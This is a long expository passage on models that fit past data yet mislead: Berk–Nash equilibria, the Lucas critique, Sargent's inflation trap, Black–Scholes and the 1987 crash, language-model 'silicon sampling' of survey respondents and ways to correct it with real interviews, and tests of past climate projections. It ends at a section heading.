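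For example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler is sure that the true figure is either 50% or 80%. At first she thinks both equally likely. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, she gives 50% a probability of 99.98%, and further tosses will generally make her even surer. Berk's measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's:

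for 50%: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020

for 80%: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105

The lower number wins.

The gambler's beliefs don't affect the coin. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) extended Berk's result to people whose choices affect their data. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, people do what is best given their beliefs, and their beliefs are the least wrong of those they consider, judged by the data their choices produce. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles in such an equilibrium.

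One of their examples is another firm with no costs. It can charge 2 or 10, and on average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. It should always charge 2, which brings in 68 instead of 20. Its managers assume that sales are a − b × price. The correct values are a = 42 and b = 4, but they have ruled out values of a above 40 and of b above 3.5. If they always charge 2, the best-fitting values predict 10 sales at the high price, which would bring in 100, so they raise the price. They then sell only 2 units and revise their estimates of a and b until the low price looks better.

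In equilibrium these managers charge 10 about one time in 36. When they do, they expect to sell 6.7 units but sell 2 on average. They keep trying both prices and never learn the right line, because they ruled it out before they started. Trying a new price would have helped the first firm only if its managers had then been willing to change the slope.

Esponda and Pouzo also analyse Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's story of an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. If performance is pure luck, a student who has just done badly will usually do better next time. On a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, students improve by 0.8 on average after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise, although neither has any effect. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise some above-average performances too. She now praises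 only the very best, so the average drop after praise grows and praise seems even more harmful.

Some wrong models do no harm. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, tax rates rise with income, and a worker who mistakes her average rate for the rate on her next pound works too much. Another worker wrongly believes that all income above an allowance is taxed at one rate, and fits a straight line to her tax bills. That line has the right slope at her own income, so she works exactly the right amount.

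### When does a better model win?

People sometimes give up a model for a better one. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) studies a decision-maker who uses one model while watching a rival. The decision-maker compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the observations so far, and switches if the rival's is higher by more than a fixed multiple, say ten.

If a consultant gave the first firm's managers the correct curve, 12 − 2p, they would still keep the wrong one, because both models predict 4 sales at a price of 4 and the results would never favor either. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that its users have some chance of settling into permanently. The users must also start with beliefs close to that equilibrium. If the consultant had arrived in the first week,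 when the managers predicted 5 sales and made 2, the correct curve would immediately have had a large advantage.

The people in Ba's analysis choose their actions using only the current model, so they never run a test to decide between the two models. Real managers with a consultant's report might well charge 3 for a week as a test. Her result applies best to people who don't run such tests.

She uses it to explain why extreme pessimism about investments should last longer than extreme optimism. Optimists invest and find out that they were wrong, but pessimists don't find out because they don't invest. This explanation is less convincing for shares, whose returns anyone can look up, than for starting a business. Ba also finds that people can abandon even a true model if the number of competing models is unlimited, because one of them will fit the chance patterns in the data better, as the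 best of a hundred worthless trading strategies might. A higher threshold for switching models prevents this if the number of competing models is limited.

### The Lucas critique

The firm's customers followed the same demand curve throughout, but people in an economy change their behaviour when they expect a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas criticised economic models on these grounds in 1976. His best-known example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high.

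Sargent and Söderström (2000) tell the usual version of the history in *The conquest of American inflation*. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found a Phillips curve in American data and suggested accepting more inflation to get less unemployment. Many economists agreed, and policymakers followed the advice. Inflation rose, but on average unemployment did not fall.

The explanation that most economists came to accept is that only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. Workers agree to wages that allow for the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheap for employers, who hire more people until wages catch up. With a normal unemployment rate of 5%, a simple version is

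unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose the government dislikes inflation and unemployment equally and tries to minimise the sum of their squares. Each year it takes the public's inflation expectations as given, and the public expects inflation to be the same as the year before.

| Year | Expected inflation | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
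| 1 | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| 3 | 3.75% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Eventually | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The policy seems to work very well in the first year. But unemployment eventually returns to 5%, where it would have been with no inflation.

Lucas's general point was that a relationship estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy. He wrote that comparisons of policies made with the models of the time were "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". A good forecasting record was therefore no defence, since it came from years when people expected the old policy. (DSGE models were the profession's main answer to him.)

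Fudenberg and Levine illustrate the critique with a peasant who can either eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes 1 in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and there is a war in half of all years. Planting leaves the peasant with 1.5 on average, so he plants. A statistician sees in the records that the high tax raises 4 and the low tax only 1, and advises the ruler to charge the high tax every year. The peasant then eats his seed, and the ruler gets nothing.

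The ruler does discover this mistake. Fudenberg and Levine contrast it with a good policy that nobody tries because it looks bad, which produces no evidence. They simulated a decision maker who can keep an old policy or try a new one, whose successes and failures are partly random. The table gives the share of time spent on the better policy, with early periods counting more. The short-sighted decision maker gives each period 50% of the weight of the previous one, and the patient decision maker gives it 90%.

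| | Short-sighted | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Bad new policy that looks slightly good | 10% | 39% |
| Good new policy that looks slightly bad | 0% | 51% |
| Bad new policy that looks very good | 6% | 48% |
| Good new policy that looks very bad | 0% | 0% |

Decision makers who try a bad policy always abandon it eventually, though they may lose a lot first. They try a good policy that looks bad only if they think a trial is worth the risk. If it looks bad enough, even a patient decision maker never tries it.

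### Sargent's inflation trap

The economist Thomas Sargent combined the two problems. In his account, the government keeps re-estimating the Phillips curve and never realises that expectations matter. QuantEcon's online lecture *Self-Confirming Equilibria* works through his numbers, which are the same as those above.

The government has settled at 5% inflation, and the public expects 5%. Its control is imperfect, so inflation is sometimes a little higher or lower than people expected, and unemployment moves the other way by the same amount. Apart from random disturbances, the data lie on the line

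unemployment = 10 − inflation

The government estimates this line correctly and concludes that zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment. A sudden fall to zero inflation would cause 10% unemployment for a while, but unemployment would return to 5% once people came to expect zero inflation. The government's only mistake is to assume that the 10 would stay the same under a different policy, and nothing in its data contradicts that assumption.

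When inflation and unemployment both contain random disturbances, the fitted line also depends on whether it predicts unemployment from inflation or inflation from unemployment. In Sargent's example, a government that uses the second line believes that each extra point of inflation removes two points of unemployment. It therefore chooses 10% inflation instead of 5%, but unemployment still averages 5%, and the data again seem to support its model. Sargent (2008) said in a presidential address to the American Economic Association that wrong models that match past data can survive in such equilibria and influence policy.

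American inflation did fall in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker was chairman of the Federal Reserve, so a complete theory has to explain how a government could escape the trap. In Sargent's explanation, the government gives more weight to recent data. By chance, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment sometimes looks worse than usual. The government then lowers inflation a little, and the new data make the trade-off look worse still, so it lowers inflation again. In a simulation of 1,000 periods, inflation dropped from about 5% almost to zero, stayed there for a long time, drifted back up and dropped again. A government that weighted all its data equally stayed in the trap, much as the program that averaged all its observations fell further and further behind a rising quantity.

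The model's inflation figures were far below actual American inflation for much of the 1970s and 1980s. Sargent and Söderström argue that this gap supports the story, because the figures are what the model would have recommended, and its recommendation to the Federal Reserve in the late 1970s would have been to cut inflation. But if we accept this argument, it is hard to see what result would count against the model.

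Sargent, Williams and Zha later estimated that economic shocks in the 1970s misled policymakers about the trade-off and that policymakers revised their beliefs continuously. Giorgio Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* also explains the history through policymakers' mistakes, but in his model the self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation. High inflation came when policymakers underestimated both the normal rate of unemployment and how long inflation lasts. Both accounts fit the postwar record, though the equilibrium has high inflation in one and low inflation in the other, so we cannot tell from that record whether the Federal Reserve was ever in Sargent's trap.

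QuantEcon's lecture *The Lost Conquest* describes a 2025 paper in which Sargent and Noah Williams apply the idea to 2021, when American inflation surged and the Federal Reserve waited more than a year before raising interest rates. The Federal Reserve had reacted firmly to inflation for decades, so each rise had faded quickly. Anyone who estimated a model from those years would conclude that inflation fades by itself, even though the policy was part of the reason it faded. The lecture simulates a central bank that learns this way, and that bank also recommends waiting in 2021. A version that keeps its beliefs from 2000 recommends raising rates above 4% before the real Federal Reserve began raising them.

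The simulated interest rates have a correlation of 0.95 with the actual ones since 1991. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each quarter's calculation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and penalises large changes. The comparison with the beliefs of 2000 is more useful, though it depends on the model fairly describing how the Federal Reserve thinks. The lecture also mentions a rival explanation, that the slow response had more to do with government finances.

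### A formula that traders used

In these cases the data misled the people who used the model. The history of the Black–Scholes formula raises the possibility that using a model can make it more accurate.

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such a right is worth, and Robert Merton extended their work. They reasoned that a trader can copy an option by holding some of the shares and adjusting the holding as the price moves, so the option should cost the same as the copy. For the right to buy a share at today's price, ignoring interest, the formula comes to roughly

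option price = 0.4 × share price × volatility × √years

With a share price of $100 and volatility of 20% a year, a three-month option is worth about $4. The derivation assumes that the share price never jumps, that its volatility is constant, and that trading costs nothing and does not move the price.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year. According to FH Magazine's *Cboe Global Markets*, Dan Galai, a doctoral student, was the first academic to test the formula there, using the exchange's first six months of data. Early prices often differed widely from the formula's, but moved much closer over the following years. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, quotes the economist Stephen Ross, who in 1987 called option pricing "the most successful theory not only in finance, but in all of economics".

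MacKenzie and Millo argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the formula succeeded by helping to change the market rather than by discovering a pattern that already existed. Traders used it to find mispriced options. If the $4 option was selling for $5, they could sell it, make the copy for $4 and keep the difference, and their selling pushed the price down towards $4. Markets also changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate. Sociologists call this effect performativity, and the title of MacKenzie's book *An engine, not a camera* (2006) refers to the idea that financial models drive markets as well as depicting them.

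This doesn't mean that any formula would have worked. Healy (2006), reviewing the book, notes that MacKenzie calls that view a "crude claim". If famous economists had published a formula that priced the same option at $8, anyone could have sold it for $8, made the copy for $4 and kept the other $4. Enough sellers would have brought the price down, whatever the economists said. The University of Turku's *Performativity in Science. The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model* (2023) also stresses that performativity needs the right conditions.

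But this reply also weakens the case for performativity. If a wrong formula would have failed because it got the cost of the copy wrong, the real one may have succeeded because it got that cost roughly right, and traders needed a few years to learn it. Prices would have moved towards the formula whether it changed the market or traders simply learned it. MacKenzie and Millo's better evidence is that the formula's assumptions became more accurate, which the theory would not explain if it merely described the market.

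### October 1987

The formula's best years ended with the crash of 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. One suspected cause was portfolio insurance, which applied the same reasoning as the formula. A pension fund that wanted to limit its losses could buy options to sell its shares at a fixed price. With portfolio insurance, it could instead imitate these options by selling shares or futures (contracts to trade later at an agreed price) as the market fell and buying them back as it rose.

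The method works if the fund can sell without moving the price, which is a fair assumption for one fund. When many funds use it, their sales push prices down, and the method then requires them to sell more. If each 1% fall leads to sales that cause a further fall of f%, bad news that alone would lower prices by 5% ends up lowering them by 5/(1 − f)%.

| Further fall caused by each 1% fall | Total fall after the bad news |
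|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.75% | 20% |

A fund that tested portfolio insurance on 1960s prices would have got the results in the first row, because nobody was using it then. The test would have been a poor guide to 1987, even though it contained no error.

How much the insurers contributed is disputed. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported that the insurers sold about $4 billion of stock-index futures on the day of the crash, more than 40% of the volume excluding floor traders' own dealings. But Richard Roll found that 19 of the 23 national markets he studied fell by more than 20% that October, including some where portfolio insurance was rare. The insurers' sales probably made the American crash worse, but they can't fully explain a worldwide fall.

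In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title term for cases in which using a model undermines its own assumptions. If the insurers' selling helped cause the crash, their use of option theory helped produce the kind of sudden jump that the theory assumes will not happen.

Option prices moved away from the formula after the crash. Traders can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that an option's price implies. If the $4 option sells for $5, the implied volatility is 25% instead of 20%. If the formula were right, all options on the same shares with the same expiry date would imply the same volatility. Since 1987, options that pay out only after a large fall in the stock market have implied a higher volatility than the others. Traders still use the formula, with a different volatility for each option, just as bankers later used the Gaussian copula with a different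 ρ for each slice of a CDO.

Nicolas Brisset disputes that the formula ever made itself true, and he treats the crash as evidence that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the formula. Part of this disagreement comes from confusing two tests. One compares the formula with option prices, and traders can make the formula pass by all using it. The other compares the formula's assumptions with how shares behave, and option trading can't guarantee that shares won't suddenly fall by a fifth. Before 1987 the formula matched option prices well, but this showed how traders priced the risk of a crash, not how large the risk was.

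### What a deliberate experiment adds

The firm in the first example needs to change its price to find its mistake, and it can choose how large a change to make. Suppose weekly sales vary randomly, with a standard deviation of one unit. At a price of 3, the managers' model predicts 5 sales and the true average is 6. After about four weeks, the average would be two standard errors above the prediction, which is reasonable evidence against the model. At a price of 3.90, the gap is only 0.1, and equally strong evidence would take about 400 weeks.

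The managers expect the cautious trial to lose as much as the bold one. In the bold trial, at a price of 3, they expect to lose 1 a week for four weeks, or 4 in total. In the cautious trial, at 3.90, they expect to lose only 0.01 a week, but over 400 weeks that also comes to 4. In fact, they would gain from either trial, and much sooner from the bold one.

How the managers choose the weeks for the lower price also matters. Suppose demand falls to 10 − 2p in slow weeks, and the managers cut the price to 3 only in those weeks. They would sell 4 units in slow weeks at a price of 3 and 4 units in normal weeks at a price of 4. They might conclude that customers don't care about the price, and years of such records would make them more confident of it. If they chose the weeks by tossing a coin, slow and normal weeks would be spread evenly between the two prices on average, and the difference in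 sales would show the effect of the price.

A small experiment can still give the wrong answer about what a policy does on a large scale. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that both grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor, which brings a total benefit of 3 in each country. If one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, and the benefit in the country that stopped falls to zero. A trial in one country therefore makes the monopolies look essential. But if both countries stopped, the investor would have nowhere better to go and would stay in both, and the benefit in each would rise to 4. Similarly, a single fund that tried portfolio insurance in a quiet market would have found that it worked. Learning what happens when everyone adopts a policy requires a trial on whole markets or groups of countries, which is expensive and often impossible.

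## Can simulated survey respondents stand in for real ones?

Experiments and surveys on real people cost money and take time, so some researchers and companies now ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, how people would answer. They call this silicon sampling. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* describes the simplest version, in which the model receives a short profile, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year, and answers a survey question in her place. The researchers repeat this for a few thousand profiles and count the answers.

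The builders of an agent-based economic model decide how much a worried household saves, but nobody decided what the simulated woman in Utah thinks about taxes. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then tune it to give the kind of answers they want. Her opinions come from the patterns the model learns this way, which are based partly on what people like her have written and what others have written about them. The computer scientist Ben Recht argues in *Purposeful Predictions* (2026) that language models are simulations of language, since training makes their output match the statistics of the text. A survey's target system is the public rather than text, and many members of the public write very little.

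Most of the assumptions behind simulated survey respondents are unknown. Researchers can't inspect them for one like the bank's assumption that its loans were independent, so they have to compare the simulated answers with those of real people.

### Averages and experiments

Lisa Argyle and colleagues started the field in 2023. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits them with showing that a model given demographic profiles could reproduce aggregate patterns in American political surveys. A year later, James Bisbee and colleagues found that the simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls, reports that they also found that relationships between answers often differed from those in a leading survey of American voters, even where the broad averages were right.

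Simulated answers that vary too little can be seriously misleading even when their average is right. On a seven-point scale, the average is 4 whether everyone answers 4 or half the public answers 1 and half answers 7.

Language models have done better at predicting the results of experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate people who saw different messages, then compared the groups' average answers. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones (0.85 in the team's earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*) and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished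 when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just reproducing results from that data.

Comparing two simulated groups may also cancel some errors. If simulated people are 10 points too favourable to vaccines whichever message they read, that error doesn't affect the difference between the groups.

However, the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the study that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A health agency could use such predictions to choose which of ten messages to test on people first, but not to decide whether the best message was worth paying for.

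### Digital twins

A more ambitious approach is to simulate particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer other questions as that person.

People don't always give the same answers two weeks later, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by the people's own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the model matches 60%, the score is 0.75. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.83 for agents given the interviews and 0.74 for agents given only demographic facts. On economic games, the interview-based agents scored only 0.66.

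Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the transcripts overlapped with the test questions. The team, mostly at Columbia University, used the public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. They invited those people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and had each person's digital twin answer the same questions.

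| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Random answers score 0.63, which makes an accuracy of 0.75 less impressive. The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over a few demographic facts, but they did help the model rank people. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

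Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone favors clean water more than higher taxes, so a twin can do well on that measure by giving the typical answer to each question. To find out who will vote for a candidate, a researcher has to compare people, and the twins' correlation across people was 0.20.

The twins' averages were also not very accurate. They missed the real averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten real people. The questions were new, which may partly explain why the twins did worse than on well-known surveys. For example, in a classic experiment on defaults, the twins tended to stick with the preselected option, as people do. They didn't in a newly designed experiment on the same effect, probably because the model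 had been trained on text about the classic one.

Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, also tested new questions, using a 2024 election survey in Taiwan. Three models were given some of each person's answers and predicted the rest with 52% accuracy. They got 67% right on attitudes to the parties but only 23% on sovereignty, a crucial subject for anyone studying Taiwan. A statistical method trained on other answers from the same population was only about 6 percentage points more accurate overall, so some of the errors occur because people are hard to predict.

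Results for subgroups are mixed. Peng and colleagues found the twins more accurate for people with more education and income. Silver Bulletin reports that simulated Democrats and Republicans tend to differ less than real ones do. But when researchers changed a simulated Lithuanian employee from a non-manager to a manager, the answers moved by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. The shift ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 across the 37 models tested, so relying on one model without checking it could have given a very different answer.

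### The right answers from the wrong people

Suppose half the public supports both policy A and policy B, and the other half supports neither. A simulation in which half the people support only A and half support only B would match the total support for each policy, but no simulated person would have the same combination of views as a real one. The bank's first program made a similar mistake when it got the average default rate right but the connections between loans wrong.

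Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For every real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person and to the most similar other real person. To focus on people who are hard to match, they took the ratio of the two distances at the 95th percentile of each set. A ratio of 1 means the simulated group covers the public as well as another sample of real people would.

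| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

In the main test, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer from the real totals, independently of the other answers. Some did slightly better than that program when the prompt included all of a simulated person's earlier answers, but none beat the copula, the formula that rating agencies had used for mortgage securities. Neither forcing the models' totals to match the real ones nor generating 10,000 respondents instead of 100 closed the gap.

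*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real employees and scored the simulated answers on such things as their spread and the correlations between them. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a copula fitted to other employees and 0.89 for the real answers of the people being simulated. Four of the seven indirect effects that were absent among the real employees (one attitude influencing performance by way of another, for example) were statistically significant in the simulated answers.

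These comparisons are a little unfair to the language models, because a copula needs real answers to the questions it simulates, and a company with a new question has none. Stronger models have also appeared since these tests, but the stronger models in the tests didn't reliably do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on the Lithuanian survey, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.74.

### A poll without people

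On 19 March 2026, the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a New York start-up valued at a billion dollars, which had simulated the respondents. The story did not originally mention the simulation. After criticism, Axios added an editor's note, and the corrected story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm".

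The mistake was easy to make because the press release (2026) from Aaru's client, the nonprofit Heartland Forward, announced a "poll" that found broad agreement among Americans and described the method only in a note near the end, as "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". The results sheet, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), refers to "respondents" throughout and says that, unlike traditional polling, Aaru's approach is not subject to factors such as bias. Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated another of the figures, that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, and attributed it to the nonprofit.

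The majority that trusted physicians was 52.6%. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a typical error of about 1.6 points, so even a real poll with that result would have left some doubt about whether a majority trusted physicians. Aaru has published too little about its method for outsiders to estimate its error. If its averages were as far off as the Columbia twins' were, the typical error on a yes-or-no question would be about 18 points. Aaru's system may be much better than that, but the results sheet contains no evidence on whether it is.

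### Was polling already a simulation?

Recht and Leif Weatherby discussed the case in the New York Times on 7 April 2026. They think silicon sampling is absurd, but that pollsters prepared the way for it. Recht summarises the argument in *Unreal Is Here* (2026). So few people now answer polls that pollsters rely heavily on statistical models to correct the results. A published percentage is therefore the pollster's estimate of public opinion, based on the sample and the pollster's beliefs about the population. News coverage has also come to treat polls as election forecasts. If prediction is all anyone wants, skipping the expensive work of asking people looks like the logical next step.

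Polls of real people also rely on modelling. Suppose that half of all voters are under 50, but only 30 of the 100 people who answer a poll are. If 60% of the older respondents and 40% of the younger ones say yes, the raw result is 54%. Weighting each age group by its share of voters lowers the result to 50%. This correction assumes that young people who answer polls think like those who don't.

That assumption may be wrong, but the 40% still came from young people. If they turn against the proposal next month, the poll will probably show it, but a simulation will do so only if the model has received information about the change. Nate Silver makes this objection in a note to the Silver Bulletin article, where he argues that cheaper modelling makes original data more valuable.

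Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) proposes letting each simulated person read the news and social media that a real person of that type would see, and Aaru does something similar. This could help with events that the training data missed, but news reports are better evidence of what happened than of how people reacted, except when they quote polls. 50+1 worries about simulations and polls drawing on each other, and it excludes simulated respondents from its averages.

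The supporters don't all claim the same thing. Ben Warner, co-founder of the British firm Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that simulation and polling are different tools, and that he probably wouldn't expect other data to beat asking people how they will vote. But he thinks his firm's system is more accurate than the simple ones academics test, and he showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which it was. One of the system's methods is to average predictions from several models and prompts. Averaging may well improve an estimate of the overall result, but it can also remove the differences between people. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all their models' answers, the result scored 0.56, lower than any single model.

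Aaru's founders go further and say that their simulations are more accurate than polls, as well as faster and cheaper. Nobody disputes the speed or the cost. On 2 November 2024, Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning the presidential election, which she lost. Silver Bulletin's poll-based forecast gave her 48.2% that day. The two forecasts are too close for one election to show which method is more accurate. Showing that would take a public record of many forecasts made before the results were known.

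### Two hundred real people

Researchers can keep a simulation tied to the public by interviewing a small random sample and simulating the same people. Suppose that 60% of a very large simulated population says yes to a question. Among 200 real people, 52% say yes, while their simulated versions say yes 61% of the time. The simulation is 9 points too high for the people anyone can check, so the researchers subtract 9 points from the total:

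corrected estimate = 60 + (52 − 61) = 51%

The same sum can be written as 52 + (60 − 61). The estimate is the real sample's 52%, lowered by one point because the simulation suggests that these 200 people were slightly more inclined to say yes than the population as a whole.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s, which combined a real sample with a model's predictions. The method also resembles how weather services correct a forecast with observations.

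With the 200 interviews alone, the typical error would be 3.5 points. The error of the corrected estimate depends on how often the simulation is wrong about individuals, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains in more general terms. If the simulation gets 15% of the 200 people wrong, the typical error falls to 2.7 points. If it gets 40% wrong, the error rises to 4.4 points, and the researchers would do better to ignore the simulation. Simulating another million people would not change either figure, because the uncertainty comes from the 200 interviews.

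A refined version reduces the risk by multiplying the simulation's one-point adjustment by a weight, which is close to zero when the simulated answers barely predict the real ones. The table shows how precise the estimate from the 200 interviews then becomes, with the best weight and an unlimited number of simulated people.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Typical error | Equivalent number of interviews |
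|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 points | 208 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 points | 267 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 points | 556 |

At the Columbia twins' average correlation of 0.2, all the simulated people together add as much information as eight more interviews. Simulations that predict individuals well could save a lot of money, and answers to some questions are much easier to predict than others. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of simulation on three long-running surveys. Correction reduced the bias of every kind, and the corrected estimates were all more precise than those from the human answers alone. When human answers are limited, they recommend using most of them for correction and fewer for training the model.

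The correction works only if the 200 people are a fair sample of the population. If young people refuse to be interviewed, the corrected estimate will be skewed too, and the pollster will again have to weight the responses. The correction also applies to only one question at one time. A simulation that is 9 points too high on a tax might be 5 points too low on immigration, and either error could change after an election.

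Small groups need their own interviews too. If only 20 of the 200 are men under 30, the typical error for that group is about 11 points without the simulation, and correcting the simulation for that group depends on the same 20 men. A survey with many questions therefore has to divide a limited number of interviews among them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* suggests predicting which questions the simulation will answer badly and putting those questions to more people.

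## What supports a model whose predictions cannot be checked in time?

A pollster can check a simulation by interviewing 200 people next week, but a government deciding how fast to cut emissions can't wait until 2100 to see how much the world warmed and how much income the heat cost. It has to rely on physical climate models, which estimate how much the planet warms for a given amount of greenhouse gas, and climate-economy models, which estimate how much income that warming costs. The physical models rest on much better evidence, partly because scientists began publishing projections in the 1970s and we can now compare those early projections with what happened.

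### Fifty years of projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with later measurements, up to 2017. Nobody could have tuned these models to temperatures that hadn't happened yet, so this was an out-of-sample test. A projection passed if the uncertainties could explain the difference between its rate of warming and the measured rate. Ten passed, four had too much warming and three had too little. In the early 1970s, predicting any warming was risky because many people thought the world had been cooling for decades.

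A projection can go wrong because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared each model's warming with its rise in forcing. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose forcing rises by 1 watt and temperature by 0.5°C in a model, while in reality they rise by 0.8 watts and 0.4°C. The projection is too warm, but the ratio of warming to forcing is 0.5 in both cases, so the model's response to forcing is right.

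By this measure, 14 of the 17 passed. The correction leaves out errors in modellers' emissions forecasts, but it relies on separate estimates of actual forcing that nobody chose to make the old models fit. It also turned one success, a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell, into a failure.

The best-known case is the projection NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Senate in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario rose 27% faster than it really did, largely because Hansen overestimated methane and halocarbons (gases used in refrigerators and sprays). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so his model still warmed about 21% too much for a given forcing. The model counts as a success only because that gap falls within the uncertainties.

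Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, so they responded too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled, as with the falling ball. Wallace Broecker, who made one of these projections in 1975, later published an article called "When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons".

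RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argues that the record should make us more confident that today's models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". Later models that allowed for the oceans mostly passed too, so this conclusion is fair for global average temperature. The comparison did not cover rainfall or regional climate.

### Physics, past climates and tuning

The warming projected for 2100 may be far greater than any that instruments have recorded, so the record since 1970 isn't enough on its own to support climate models. Scientists can also test parts of a model separately. For example, they can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Britain's Met Office uses versions of one atmospheric model for both weather and climate, so daily forecasts test how the model handles winds and storms, but not ice sheets or the deep ocean,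 which change over decades.

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo provided another test. After the eruption, Hansen and colleagues predicted that the haze would cool the Earth by about half a degree by late 1992, and temperatures fell by roughly that much.

Past climates test a model under conditions very different from today's. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues reported that a leading American model, CESM2, simulated the last ice age as more than 11°C colder than the pre-industrial climate. Evidence such as ocean sediments suggests a difference of about 6°C. Zhu's team traced the error mainly to the model's clouds, which also made it unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide.

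Clouds are much smaller than the grid squares of a climate model, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas whose parameters have to be tuned. Hausfather and colleagues warn that simulations of past temperatures are not always independent of this tuning. One group in Hamburg described adjusting its model, mainly through the clouds, to warm by about 3°C when carbon dioxide doubles, because that gave a good match to the temperature record. Since the match comes from calibration, it is only a weak test of the model.

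### The IPCC's two-thirds

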